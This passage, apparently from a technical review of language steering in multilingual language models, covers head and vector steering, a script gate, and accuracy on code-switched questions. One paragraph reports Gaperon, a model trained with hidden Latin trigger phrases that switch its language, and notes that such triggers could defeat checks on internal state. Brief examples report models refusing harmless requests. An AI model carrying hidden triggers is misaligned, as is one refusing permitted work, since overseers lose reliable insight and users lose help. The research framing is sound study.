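Training can improve that choice. Oh and colleagues trained OLMo 3.1 on 1,079 pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer was in the language of the grammatical frame. On English sentences with Korean phrases, the share of answers in English rose by 8 or 9 points. On English sentences with Chinese phrases, which weren't in the training data, it rose from 32% to just under half. When the instruction and the material were in different languages, training led to a gain of 6 points in one direction and a loss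 of 4 in the other.

An operator could also combine the approaches by using a separate program to infer the expected language and then steering towards it. Oh and colleagues didn't test this. It would remove the 52% ceiling, but whenever the program inferred the wrong language, steering would enforce that language.

### Names, quotations and code

A user who wants an Arabic answer may still want "Python" in Latin letters, a quotation in its original language, or working code. A program could turn steering off for those passages. This is easiest for code, because models usually mark where a code block begins and ends. Names have no such marker, and by the time the program recognises a quotation, the steered model may already have translated its first words. Turning steering off also doesn't undo its earlier effects, because later tokens still attend to tokens the model processed while steered.

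The closest tested remedy works on the choice of tokens instead of the activations. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to read the model's final internal state and predict which scripts the next token may use. The network distinguishes Chinese and Japanese characters, Latin letters, symbols, and everything else. The gate blocks a script for one step only if the network rules it out and the model might plausibly pick a token in it.

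This works because the model usually ranks a suitable token highly. When Qwen3-8B was about to switch to another script, a token in the right language was among its top three candidates 99.3% of the time, although a token in the wrong language ranked first in 57% of cases.

The researchers tested the gate on translations into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai whose reference translations contained no Latin letters. The share of Qwen3-8B's translations with stray Latin letters fell from 12.1% to 2.0%, and the BLEU score stayed at 12.1. Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test changed little, from 61.4% to 61.8%. On programming problems posed in Arabic and Hebrew, the share solved at the first attempt fell slightly, from 67.9% to 67.2%.

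The gate is less accurate at keeping foreign words that belong in the answer. Human annotators identified cases where Qwen3-8B had used English naturally, and the gate allowed 86.7% of them. At that rate, if each decision were independent, an answer with five such terms would keep them all only about half the time. On a second set of sentences, where Latin letters could be appropriate in the translation, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with any Latin letters fell from 46.3% to 25.9%. The share in the reference translations was 38.4%, so the gate probably removed some legitimate English along with the errors.

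The gate works by script, so it can't tell English from Spanish. It also learned from the model's own predictions, so it probably wouldn't help when the model has misjudged which language the user wants for the whole answer. It has an advantage over a fixed vector because its decision depends on the text so far.

Prompting was much less effective than the gate at preventing language mixing. Zhang, Huang and colleagues described the problem to Qwen3-8B, gave an example and told it to avoid mixing languages. This reduced the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%, while the gate reduced it to 0.1%. An instruction can set the language of an answer without preventing occasional slips into another language.

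### Steering only when it seems necessary

Michaelov and colleagues note that most language-steering methods add a push that doesn't depend on the model's current state. Their own optimal-control method and the basin method of Finlayson and colleagues adjust the push to that state, and add none when it already matches the target language. Michaelov and colleagues reason that a sentence's nearest neighbour in another language should have the same meaning, so a minimal push should preserve the content.

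Neither method checks whether the operator's target language is the one the user wants. For the German translation request, setting the strength separately for each token could make matters worse, because Michaelov's method would push harder toward French the more clearly the model was following the request. In the earlier example, a token that scored 3 was pushed by 1.55 times the classifier vector. If a token in a German answer scored −6 for French, it would be pushed by 3.8 times the vector.

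Another option is to let the model start without steering, check the language of its first sentence, and restart with steering if the language is wrong. Models already answer most ordinary prompts in the right language, so most answers would need no steering. In Oh and colleagues' tests with mixed prompts, when a model answered an English-framed question in Korean, it nearly always did so from the start and rarely switched back, so an early check would catch most of these errors.

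The check still needs to know which language to expect, and it wouldn't catch a change of language halfway through a long answer. The gate shows that intervening only when a wrong token is likely can work for stray scripts. There is no comparable test of turning on head steering after a mismatch, so its effect on the content of the restarted answer is unknown.

Planted phrases could also make checks on the model's internal state fail. The developers of Gaperon, the English–French model family, trained it to switch from English to French or German when given one of two three-word Latin phrases, as a harmless way to study hidden triggers. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues compared the ten heads that responded most to each phrase with the ten that responded most to ordinary text in the language it triggers. The two lists shared 3 to 6 heads, depending on the model and language, so the phrases seem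 to use much of the model's normal machinery for choosing a language.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French phrase through the 8B model in more detail. Many heads in the early layers contributed to the effect, but none accounted for more than about 3% of it. The feed-forward block in the last layer contributed 62%. Through much of the middle and late layers, classifiers trained to recognise French classified the model's state as English, yet disrupting that state at any layer stopped the switch to French.

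This agrees with the earlier finding that the phrase and ordinary French cues come together near the output, but gives individual heads a smaller role. The two experiments used different measures and disrupted the phrase in different ways, so they don't directly contradict each other. The later experiment covers only one model and one language. If its result holds more widely, a method that decides whether to steer by reading the language in the middle layers could detect English there and not steer, even though the model is about to write French.

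### Evidence in another language

Changing language heads can also change which facts a model reports. Liu and colleagues tested this on Aya-23-8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral-7B with prompts that gave two conflicting accounts of Alice's profession in different languages, followed by a question in English. In one example, Alice was a scientist in the Chinese text and a teacher in the Hindi text. The unchanged model answered "teacher". Strengthening the heads LAHIS had selected for Chinese, or weakening those for Hindi, changed the answer to "scientist".

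The full test used 450 to 720 prompts per language. Without intervention, the models tended to follow the second text, probably because it was closer to the question. Liu and colleagues then either strengthened the heads for the first text's language or switched off those for the second's. Reliance on the first text rose by about 10 percentage points, and reliance on the second fell by about 12. The 2-point difference suggests that about 2 in 100 answers shifted to following neither text, though both figures are rounded averages.

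In the Chinese and Hindi example, both answers were in English, so the new fact didn't come from a change in output language. The heads affected which text the model drew on. This fits how LAHIS works, since it selects heads that help the model process text in a language, whether or not they determine the language of the answer.

A weakness of the test is that the intervention always favoured the text further from the question, so anything that reduced the model's preference for nearby text could have produced a similar shift. Liu and colleagues compared the heads they selected with random ones in other experiments, but apparently not in this one. Repeating the test with random heads, and with the favoured text nearer the question half the time, would show how much of the shift depends on language.

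A company that knows its Thai product manual is current and its English one is out of date could use this effect to make the model more likely to follow the Thai version when the two conflict. Systems that search for documents before answering often put several languages into one prompt, and which of the conflicting sources they follow can depend on the language of the prompt. But removing the outdated manual, or telling the model which one to use, would be simpler and easier to check than steering. A shift of about 10 points also leaves many answers unchanged.

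The same effect is a fault when the operator only wanted to set the language of the answer. If a user pastes in a new English safety notice and an old Thai one, a model with weakened English heads might give the old advice in fluent Thai. The user couldn't tell from the answer that steering had affected which notice the model used.

This is a concern for the method that stopped Mistral-7B from writing English summaries, because it also switches off English heads chosen by LAHIS. The summarisation test couldn't reveal the problem, since each article and its instruction were in the same language. Before using the method with documents in different languages, an operator should test it on conflicting sources where the correct fact is in English half the time.

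Steering only the tokens that the model generates might help. Liu and colleagues' multipliers apply to every token, so they change how the model processes the documents as well as how it writes the answer. The method that adds average head outputs during generation doesn't change how the model processes the prompt. But the model still attends to the documents as it writes, so steering could still affect which facts it chooses.

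Choosing heads by activation patching may also be safer. In the coloured-shapes task, copying the outputs of heads chosen this way changed the language and left the shape the same. But each question had only one image, so the task doesn't show what would happen if two sources conflicted. Neither remedy has been tested on a conflict like the one about Alice.

### Losing the task

Steering can also make a model's reply stray from what the user said. In one example from *Steering the Language Axis*, Llama 3.2 1B received a Spanish sentence about mice that were no longer diabetic. Without steering, it refused to help, in Spanish. With a strength of 1 at layer 9, it replied about mice in a mixture of Spanish and English. With a strength of 2, it wrote fluent English but suggested that the statement came from a politician or public figure.

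The choice of layer can matter just as much. In the same work, Qwen3.5 2B was steered into Spanish after an English sentence about diabetes research. With steering at layer 18, the model repeated details about the researcher named in the sentence. With the same strength at layer 19, the model wrote that it hoped the information would be useful and asked what the user's question was about. These are single examples of what can go wrong, so they don't establish how often it does.

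*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) measured this kind of loss across 50 behaviours, though none involved steering the language of the answer. The study used vectors to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards personality traits, writing styles, stock characters such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that were prompted instead. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

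As steering strength rose, the intended behaviour became clearer at first and then faded, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20, and their averages cover all trials. If those trials include strengths well above the best one, the average loss is larger than a careful operator would see.

Language steering can reduce relevance much less than this. In *CLaS-Bench*, the same Llama model scored 85.5 for relevance with a tuned difference-of-means vector and 88.5 with an English instruction. The questions and judges differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a gap of 3 points is far smaller than one of 35 or more. Language steering therefore doesn't always cause large losses of relevance, though steering too hard or at the wrong layer can cause them.

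The type of behaviour also matters. Steering expressed personality traits slightly better than prompting the same model did (90.8 against 87.9), but for public figures it scored only 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak think steering can change the manner of an answer but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. Switching a model into French may be more like changing its manner, since it already knows French well, while switching it into a language it barely knows could be closer to requiring new knowledge.

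Steering fewer tokens doesn't necessarily keep the model on task. Finlayson and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a harmless question and steered it with a refusal vector. Steering only the first token position of the response, at a fairly high strength, made the model refuse, and it continued the refusal without further steering. A language vector that changes only the opening word could similarly lead the model to translate when the user wanted an explanation.

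A clear instruction helps a model stay on task while it is being steered. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Qwen3.5 2B switched from English to Chinese in 83% of cases with an instruction alone, 90% with steering alone and 95% with both. From Chinese to English, all three methods worked every time, so steering added nothing. These figures measure only the language of the output. An operator who needs relevant answers in the right language could state both the task and the language in the prompt, then look for the weakest vector that still improves language accuracy. At each strength, the operator would also need to check that the answers remain relevant.

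## Accuracy when the input mixes languages

Even without steering, models tend to answer questions that mix two languages less accurately than questions entirely in English. An operator who tests steering on mixed questions has to measure that loss first to avoid attributing it to steering. Some researchers have used steering to recover part of the lost accuracy, but they steered whole layers, and their aim was to help the model understand the prompt rather than to set the language of the answer.

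### The loss before steering

*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the same factual questions. The table shows an example question with Korean as the other language, and the average scores of ten models across nine such languages.

| Version | Example | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | Who wrote Pride and Prejudice? | 14.8 |
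| Mixed, English grammar | Who wrote 오만과 편견? | 11.3 |
| Mixed, other language's grammar | 누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요? | 8.7 |
| Other language | 누가 오만과 편견을 썼나요? | 6.7 |

F1 here measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 100. It is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Jane Austen", the answer "Austen" scores 67.

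The scores are low because the questions come from SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions that is hard even in English. A fall from 14.8 to 8.7 is about six points, or 41% of the English score. Low baselines also make small gains hard to interpret. One more fully correct answer per hundred questions adds one point, and most of the steering gains on these questions are about that size.

The models had to answer in English whatever the language of the question, so part of the loss could come from switching languages between question and answer. Mixing itself can also lower scores. Three of the ten models, all Qwen models, did worse on mixed questions with the other language's grammar than on questions wholly in that language. Qwen3.5 27B, for example, scored 10.4 on the mixed questions and 11.8 on the unmixed ones. In the other seven models, the scores fell in the same order as in the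 table.

Three models that Park and colleagues accessed through an online service also lost accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.4 in English, 20.8 on mixed questions and 9.3 in the other languages, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 19.6, 17.7 and 16.1, respectively. Neither is a current top model, so the loss may be smaller in the strongest ones.

### How much the grammatical frame matters

The mixed questions came from CodeMixQA, a benchmark from *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026). For each of 12 languages, GPT-5.2 rewrote 1,000 English questions in four ways: with random switches between English and that language, with switches chosen to sound natural, with English grammar, and with the other language's grammar. Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu also have versions in Latin letters, because people often type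 them that way when they mix in English.

Across 11 models, mixing languages lowered the score by about 11% on average. GPT-4.1 fell from 40.1 to 36.8 and GPT-OSS 20B from 22.3 to 16.5, while Qwen3 4B lost almost nothing. The choice of grammar mattered much less than in Park's results, with averages of 14.9 for English grammar and 14.4 for the other language's. Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better with the other language's grammar, although it had done worse with that grammar in Park's test.

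Since the questions overlap, the difference probably comes from how the two groups ran and scored the test. Park and colleagues asked for a short answer with no explanation and scored it by counting shared words. Winata and colleagues used a judge model for scoring, and the reasoning models they tested worked through the questions in English, even when most of a question was in another language. Reasoning in English may reduce the effect of the question's grammar, but that can't explain the result for Llama 3.3, which isn't a reasoning model.

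Native speakers rated the questions with English grammar least natural, at 2.99 out of 5, and those with the other language's grammar most natural, at 3.88. Models therefore do best on the mixed questions that bilingual people are least likely to write. An operator who tests only questions like "Who wrote 오만과 편견?" could underestimate the loss of accuracy for real users.

In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested mixing in both directions on tasks with higher scores: reading comprehension, multiple-choice knowledge questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet replace nouns in a text with nouns from another language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for English and Arabic.

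| Model | English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic with English nouns | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 47 | 48 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 48 | 44 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 66 | 66 | 61 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69 | 65 | 66 | 63 |

Every model did worse when English text contained Arabic nouns and better when Arabic text contained English nouns. For three of the four models, accuracy on the two kinds of mixed text differed by no more than a point, so the language of the grammar seems to have mattered little. Most of these results fit a simpler explanation, that accuracy rises with the share of the text in the model's strongest language. The Qwen models that did worst on mixed questions are an exception.

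Ungrammatical switching wasn't clearly worse than switching nouns. When Mohamed and colleagues replaced about 20% of the words in the English text, chosen at random, with Arabic words, Llama 3.1 70B scored 68%, slightly higher than with Arabic nouns.

They also tried telling the models that the text mixed two languages, but the results varied widely. For English text with Chinese nouns, Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy rose from 65% to 72%, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 67% to 50%. Qwen's 72% is higher than its score on plain English without the instruction, so the instruction must have helped with something besides the mixing. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 14,600 examples of writing mixed text gave steadier results but recovered only three or four points.

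### Anchor bias

Park and colleagues wanted to know whether a model represents a mixed question more like its English version or more like its version in the other language. At each layer $\ell$, they average the residual stream over the tokens of a question $q$ to get one vector, $r_\ell(q)$. The anchor bias of the mixed question is the difference between two cosine similarities:

$$AB_\ell = \cos\left(r_\ell(q_{\text{mixed}}),\ r_\ell(q_{\text{English}})\right) - \cos\left(r_\ell(q_{\text{mixed}}),\ r_\ell(q_{\text{other}})\right)$$

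A positive value means that the mixed question lies closer to the English version. Raw similarities are hard to compare between models, because even unrelated questions have an average similarity of 0.79 to 0.98, depending on the model. So they rescale each similarity $s$ using the average for unrelated questions, $\mu_\ell$:

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - \mu_\ell}{1 - \mu_\ell}$$

Suppose a mixed question has a similarity of 0.96 with the English version and 0.94 with the Korean one, and that unrelated questions average 0.90. The rescaled similarities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the anchor bias is +0.2, ten times the raw difference of 0.02.

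The bias, averaged over the upper half of the layers, was +0.25 for questions with English grammar, such as "Who wrote 오만과 편견?", and −0.32 for questions with the other language's grammar, such as "누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요?". The gap was small in early layers and widest in the last 30%. A similar gap appeared when Spanish replaced English as the reference language, so it isn't specific to English.

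Grammar explains only part of the gap. English words made up 59% of the tokens in questions with English grammar and 40% in the others. When Park and colleagues kept only questions that were 45 to 55% English, the gap in Aya Expanse 8B shrank from 1.30 to 0.38, and in Qwen3.5 9B from 1.74 to 0.55. (These gaps come from a question-by-question calculation, so they are on a different scale from the averages above.)

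Changing only the word order also had a limited effect. On a scale where ordinary English is +1 and ordinary Korean is −1, English words in Korean order scored +0.65, and Korean words in English order scored −0.88. The words determine which language the representation is closer to, and their order shifts it somewhat.

Across models and types of grammar, an anchor bias towards English also correlated with a smaller loss of accuracy (correlation 0.485). But both could depend on how much English a question contains, so finding out whether moving the representation towards English helps would require an experiment that moves it.

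### CANVAS, step by step

CANVAS (Contextual Anchor-based Neural Vector Alignment Steering) moves the representation while the model processes the prompt. It first sorts the question's tokens into English, the other language, and neutral tokens such as numbers and punctuation. It distinguishes Korean and Hindi from English by script, and uses a language-detection program for Spanish, French and Toba Batak, which use the Latin alphabet.

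The model then reads the question once without any change. In each of the last 30% of layers, CANVAS averages the vectors of the English tokens, which gives the "canvas" $c_\ell$, and the vectors of the other-language tokens, which gives $a_\ell$. The direction from the other language to English is

$$u_\ell = \frac{c_\ell - a_\ell}{\|c_\ell - a_\ell\|}$$

The next step scores how far the whole question leans towards English. With $m_\ell$ as the average over the tokens of both languages, the score $\gamma$ is the cosine similarity between $m_\ell$ and $u_\ell$, averaged over the chosen layers. It is negative when the question leans towards the other language. The score sets the strength of the intervention:

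$$\alpha = 0.45 - 1.5\,\gamma, \quad \text{limited to between } 0.05 \text{ and } 0.75$$

Finally, the model reads the question again, and CANVAS pulls every other-language token towards the canvas:

$$h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,h_{\ell,t} + \alpha\,c_\ell$$

This has the same form as the head interventions described earlier, but it applies to the residual stream of a whole layer instead of one head. An $\alpha$ of 1 would replace the token's vector completely, but $\alpha$ is capped at 0.75, so at least a quarter of the original vector always remains. After the second reading, the model writes its answer without further steering.

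One question, written in Korean with a few words in Latin letters, was about when a great fire damaged the Süleymaniye Mosque. Its $\gamma$ was −0.396, so the formula gives 1.04, which the limit reduces to 0.75. Llama 3.1 8B answered 2019 without CANVAS and 1660, the correct year, with it. On a Spanish question about when the designer Mowalola Ogunlesi left Central Saint Martins, the same model correctly answered 2018 without CANVAS but answered 2017 with it.

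The mosque example also shows that the sorting can be rough. In a Korean question, every word in Latin letters counts as English, so the "English" average for this example includes the pieces of a Turkish name.

### How much CANVAS recovers

Park and colleagues tested CANVAS on 13 models with the four kinds of mixed question in CodeMixQA. The control pulled the same tokens in a random direction. A selection of the F1 scores shows the range:

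| Model | Unsteered | Random direction | CANVAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.79 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.77 | 6.82 | 6.91 |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.91 | 6.93 | 8.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.89 | 12.98 | 13.20 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 14.14 | 14.22 | 15.40 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 15.80 | 16.07 | 17.53 |

CANVAS added an average of 0.82 points across the 13 models, and the random direction added 0.13. The gains were statistically significant in every model except Mixtral and Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen3.6 35B gained the most. It had scored 21.4 on plain English questions, and CANVAS recovered roughly 30% of the points it had lost when the questions mixed languages. Most of the gain came from questions with the other language's grammar, where it gained 3.58 points, compared with 0.66 on questions with English grammar.

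CANVAS works better when it changes only the late layers. In a test on eight of the models, which averaged 7.9 unsteered, applying it to the last 30% of layers raised the average to 8.64, while applying it to the last 90% lowered it to 5.64. Pulling tokens together in early layers probably erases what the words mean before the model has combined them.

It is less clear why CANVAS works. In a separate comparison on Qwen3 30B, Park and colleagues tried several alternatives:

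| Method on Qwen3 30B | F1 |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.81 |
| Random direction, matched in length | 8.18 |
| Canvas unrelated to the question | 8.65 |
| Kirtane and Huang's difference of averages | 8.67 |
| CANVAS | 8.75 |

The unrelated canvas achieved 95% of the gain, so the English words of the particular question contribute very little. A random direction achieved 71%, although a random direction gained this model almost nothing in the main test. The difference may be because the control in this comparison matched the length of the push. The benefit looks much less specific to English in this comparison than in the main test.

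One possible explanation is that all of these interventions disturb the late-layer vectors of the other-language tokens. If those vectors were causing errors, almost any change of the right size might help. Shrinking the vectors without adding anything in their place would test this.

Steering has little practical value on such questions either way. When Park and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B one retrieved passage with each question, its unsteered score rose from 5.81 to 19.71, and CANVAS then raised it to 20.60. Without the passage, CANVAS added 1.70. An operator whose users ask hard factual questions in mixed language would gain far more from adding a search tool than from steering.

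### Dialogues and answers in other languages

PingPong is a more realistic test, with multiple-choice questions about conversations between several speakers that people wrote in mixed languages. Averaged over four models, CANVAS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 61.6% on Hausa–English conversations and from 21.9% to 24.3% on Indonesian–English ones. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, so the models did barely better than chance on the Indonesian–English questions, with or without CANVAS.

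CANVAS raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points on the two bilingual sets and 1.1 points on dialogues in three languages, where two of the four models did slightly worse with it. The method sorts tokens into only two languages, so it isn't well suited to three.

In a direct comparison on 100 PingPong questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% with CANVAS and 43% with Kirtane and Huang's method. Most of that 29-point gap is probably there because Kirtane and Huang's method lowered accuracy, since CANVAS improved the same model by less than two points on the full set of 1,683 questions. The comparison has no unsteered score to confirm this.

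In the test most relevant to an operator who wants to set the answer language, Park and colleagues told Qwen3.5 9B to answer in Korean or Spanish while CANVAS still pulled the question towards English. They compared the answers with translated references. CANVAS improved Korean answers by 0.41 points and Spanish answers by 0.49. When the model answered in English, the gains were 0.63 for Korean–English questions and 0.25 for Spanish–English ones.

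If CANVAS only prepared the model to write English, it should have lowered these scores. An operator can, it seems, steer how the model reads a prompt towards one language and still get the answer in another. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a single model and gains of under half a point. Also, many answers to questions like these are years or names, which can match the reference whatever language the model writes in. An instruction set the answer language, so the test didn't cover steering towards Korean and English at once.

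### Recovering the quality of Hinglish answers

In *Competence Collapse in Code-Mixed Generation*, Yadav (2026) studied longer answers to prompts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English that people usually type in Latin letters. The paper's steering method, Cross-Lingual Activation Steering (CLAS), is unrelated to *CLaS-Bench* despite the similar name.

The prompts asked for practical help in ten fields, such as what to do about severe stomach pain. In English, a model might give a clear list of steps, while in Hinglish it might only advise seeing a doctor. Across nine models and 600 prompts, the quality score was 11.3% lower in Hinglish than in English.

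This score, called instructional density, counts sentences that contain a command and adds half a point for each structured block, such as a list. Three bilingual annotators also rated answers from 1 to 10, and their ratings agreed closely with a judge model's. Even so, instructional density doesn't measure accuracy, so a list of confident but wrong medical instructions could score well.

To build the steering vector, Yadav takes 50 prompts in both English and Hinglish, subtracts the Hinglish vector from the English one at the last token of each prompt, and averages the differences. The method then adds this vector $v$ to every prompt token at a layer halfway through the model, scaled to the length of the token's own vector:

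$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}\,\|h_t\|$$

The reported results use $\alpha = 1$, which makes the added vector as long as the original one. This is a large change, but, as with CANVAS, it is applied only before the model starts writing.

According to the annotators, five of the six steered models improved. The gains ranged from 1.53 points for Nous Hermes 2 to 5.61 for Phi-3.5 Mini, while Qwen 2.5 7B fell by 0.71. The average gain was 2.10. On Phi-3.5 Mini, a random vector lowered the score by 2.45 points, which is good evidence that the direction of the steering vector mattered. Asking the same model to reason in English before translating added only 0.12 points.

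Phi's reported gain of 5.61 points is hard to believe. Its answers averaged 4.39 out of 10 in the comparison of nine models, so the gain would give it a perfect 10, but the score reported elsewhere after steering is about 8.6. The results for the other models are more modest and more plausible.

A model could score higher just by switching to English, so it matters whether the answers stayed in Hinglish. Yadav measures mixing as one minus the share of the more common language, so 0 means a single language and 0.5 an even split. The steered answers reportedly had an index of about 0.4, which would mean a 60–40 mixture. But there is no breakdown by model and no figure for the unsteered answers, so some models may have drifted towards English while others didn't. With $\alpha$ above 2, models could answer entirely in English despite an instruction to use Hinglish.

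### What nobody has measured

CANVAS and CLAS both steer whole layers, only at the prompt tokens, to help the model use what it knows in English. Steering attention heads to force an output language has a different aim and usually acts on the tokens the model generates. No published experiment appears to have steered language heads on code-switched prompts and measured task accuracy.

Two experiments come close to testing how steering attention heads affects accuracy on mixed-language input. Liu and colleagues changed heads while the prompt contained several languages, but measured which of two conflicting texts the model followed rather than accuracy. Goncharov and colleagues used text that was half English, but steered layers rather than individual heads and didn't measure task accuracy.

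### What head steering would probably do to mixed questions

Forcing the answer's language would probably work about as well on mixed-language questions as on single-language ones, at least for short answers, because replacing head outputs was enough to override the clear language cues in single-language questions, and the cues in mixed questions are weaker.

The effect on task accuracy is harder to predict and should depend on which tokens the operator steers. If steering starts only when the model begins its answer, the model has already processed the mixed-language question as usual, so steering won't correct any errors made at that stage. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly in English and 60% when the questions mix languages would still score about 60%, or less if steering itself lowers accuracy.

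Steering the prompt tokens as well could raise or lower accuracy. Steering them towards English might have some of the same benefit as CANVAS. Steering them towards Korean would push the English words of "누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요?" away from the language in which the model knows most about the book, which should lower accuracy if Park's account of anchor bias is right. If the results for random directions and unrelated canvases are a better guide, the direction may matter much less than the size of the change.

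Zeroing heads that LAHIS ranks highly for one language is the riskiest choice. Mistral-7B could work without its English heads when the article and the instruction were both in Thai. But in a mixed question, the English words are often the names and technical terms that the answer depends on. Weakening the heads that help the model read English could reduce accuracy more than it would on a question wholly in Thai.

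Steering language heads should affect the model's handling of the grammatical frame less, since word order depends largely on other heads. *Separating Syntax from Language* found word-order heads in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse with up to three to five times the average head's influence, while the one it found in the smaller mGPT had less than twice the average. Steering is therefore probably less likely to disrupt how a larger model handles the grammar of a mixed prompt. The paper used translation prompts, though, and the heads may behave differently when the question itself is mixed.

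Steering may also reduce accuracy when the model reasons at length. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, examined how models mix languages in their reasoning after prompts in a single language. The models often quoted the prompt in its original language and then reasoned about it in English, or in Chinese after many Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts. Across more than 80,000 reasoning texts, correct answers were associated with mostly English reasoning and with language switches that used words with the right meaning. Steering every token towards Thai would discourage both the English reasoning and the switches.

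These are correlations, and harder questions could cause both messier mixing and more wrong answers. Lin and Jurgens also found that frequent switching correlated with wrong answers, whereas Winata and colleagues report that models did better on *prompts* that switched more often. These findings may not conflict, because the CodeMixQA prompts that switched most generally had English grammar, which may be what helped.

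Steering language heads only while the model writes would probably leave most of the accuracy loss from mixed-language input in place and cause a small additional loss. This is a guess based on experiments that each differ from the real case in at least one important way.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

The experiment needs each question in four versions, as in Park's test: English, the other language, a mix with English grammar, and a mix with the other language's grammar. CodeMixQA has most of these, but its questions are too hard. When a model gets 85% of them wrong in English, there are few right answers that steering could make wrong. School maths problems or questions about a short passage would be better, with bilingual speakers checking that the mixed versions sound natural and keep the meaning.

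For each question, the model should be steered once towards English and once towards the other language. Otherwise a benefit from using English could be mistaken for a benefit from steering. The model should be a chat model whose language heads are already known or can be found by repeating the search of Lasnier and colleagues.

For each version and target language, the comparison would include:

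- the unsteered model, and the model with an instruction that names the answer language
- replacing the outputs of the language heads with their averages for the target language
- adding a difference-of-means vector at one layer
- the same two interventions with random heads from the same layers and a random vector of the same length

The two interventions should have similar language accuracy on a separate set of questions before anyone compares their effects on content. Otherwise, the stronger one will look more harmful just because it is stronger. Testing each intervention on the generated tokens alone, and then on the prompt and generated tokens together, would also help separate damage to how the model reads the prompt from damage to how it writes the answer.

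Language and content need separate scores, for the reasons given earlier. The most informative number is then the extra loss on mixed questions. If $A$ is task accuracy in any language, it is

$$E = \left(A^{\text{steered}}_{\text{mixed}} - A^{\text{unsteered}}_{\text{mixed}}\right) - \left(A^{\text{steered}}_{\text{single}} - A^{\text{unsteered}}_{\text{single}}\right)$$

Suppose steering lowers accuracy from 70% to 67% on single-language questions and from 60% to 52% on mixed ones. The losses are 3 and 8 points, so $E$ is −5. The steered scores differ by 15 points, but 10 of those were there before steering. If steering random heads also gave −5, the extra loss would come from disturbing a model that was already less accurate on mixed questions, not from anything the language heads encode.

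If steering changes whether the answer is right on about 15% of questions in each version, a test needs roughly 950 matched questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. CodeMixQA has 1,000 questions per language, so a benchmark of the same size with easier questions would be large enough.
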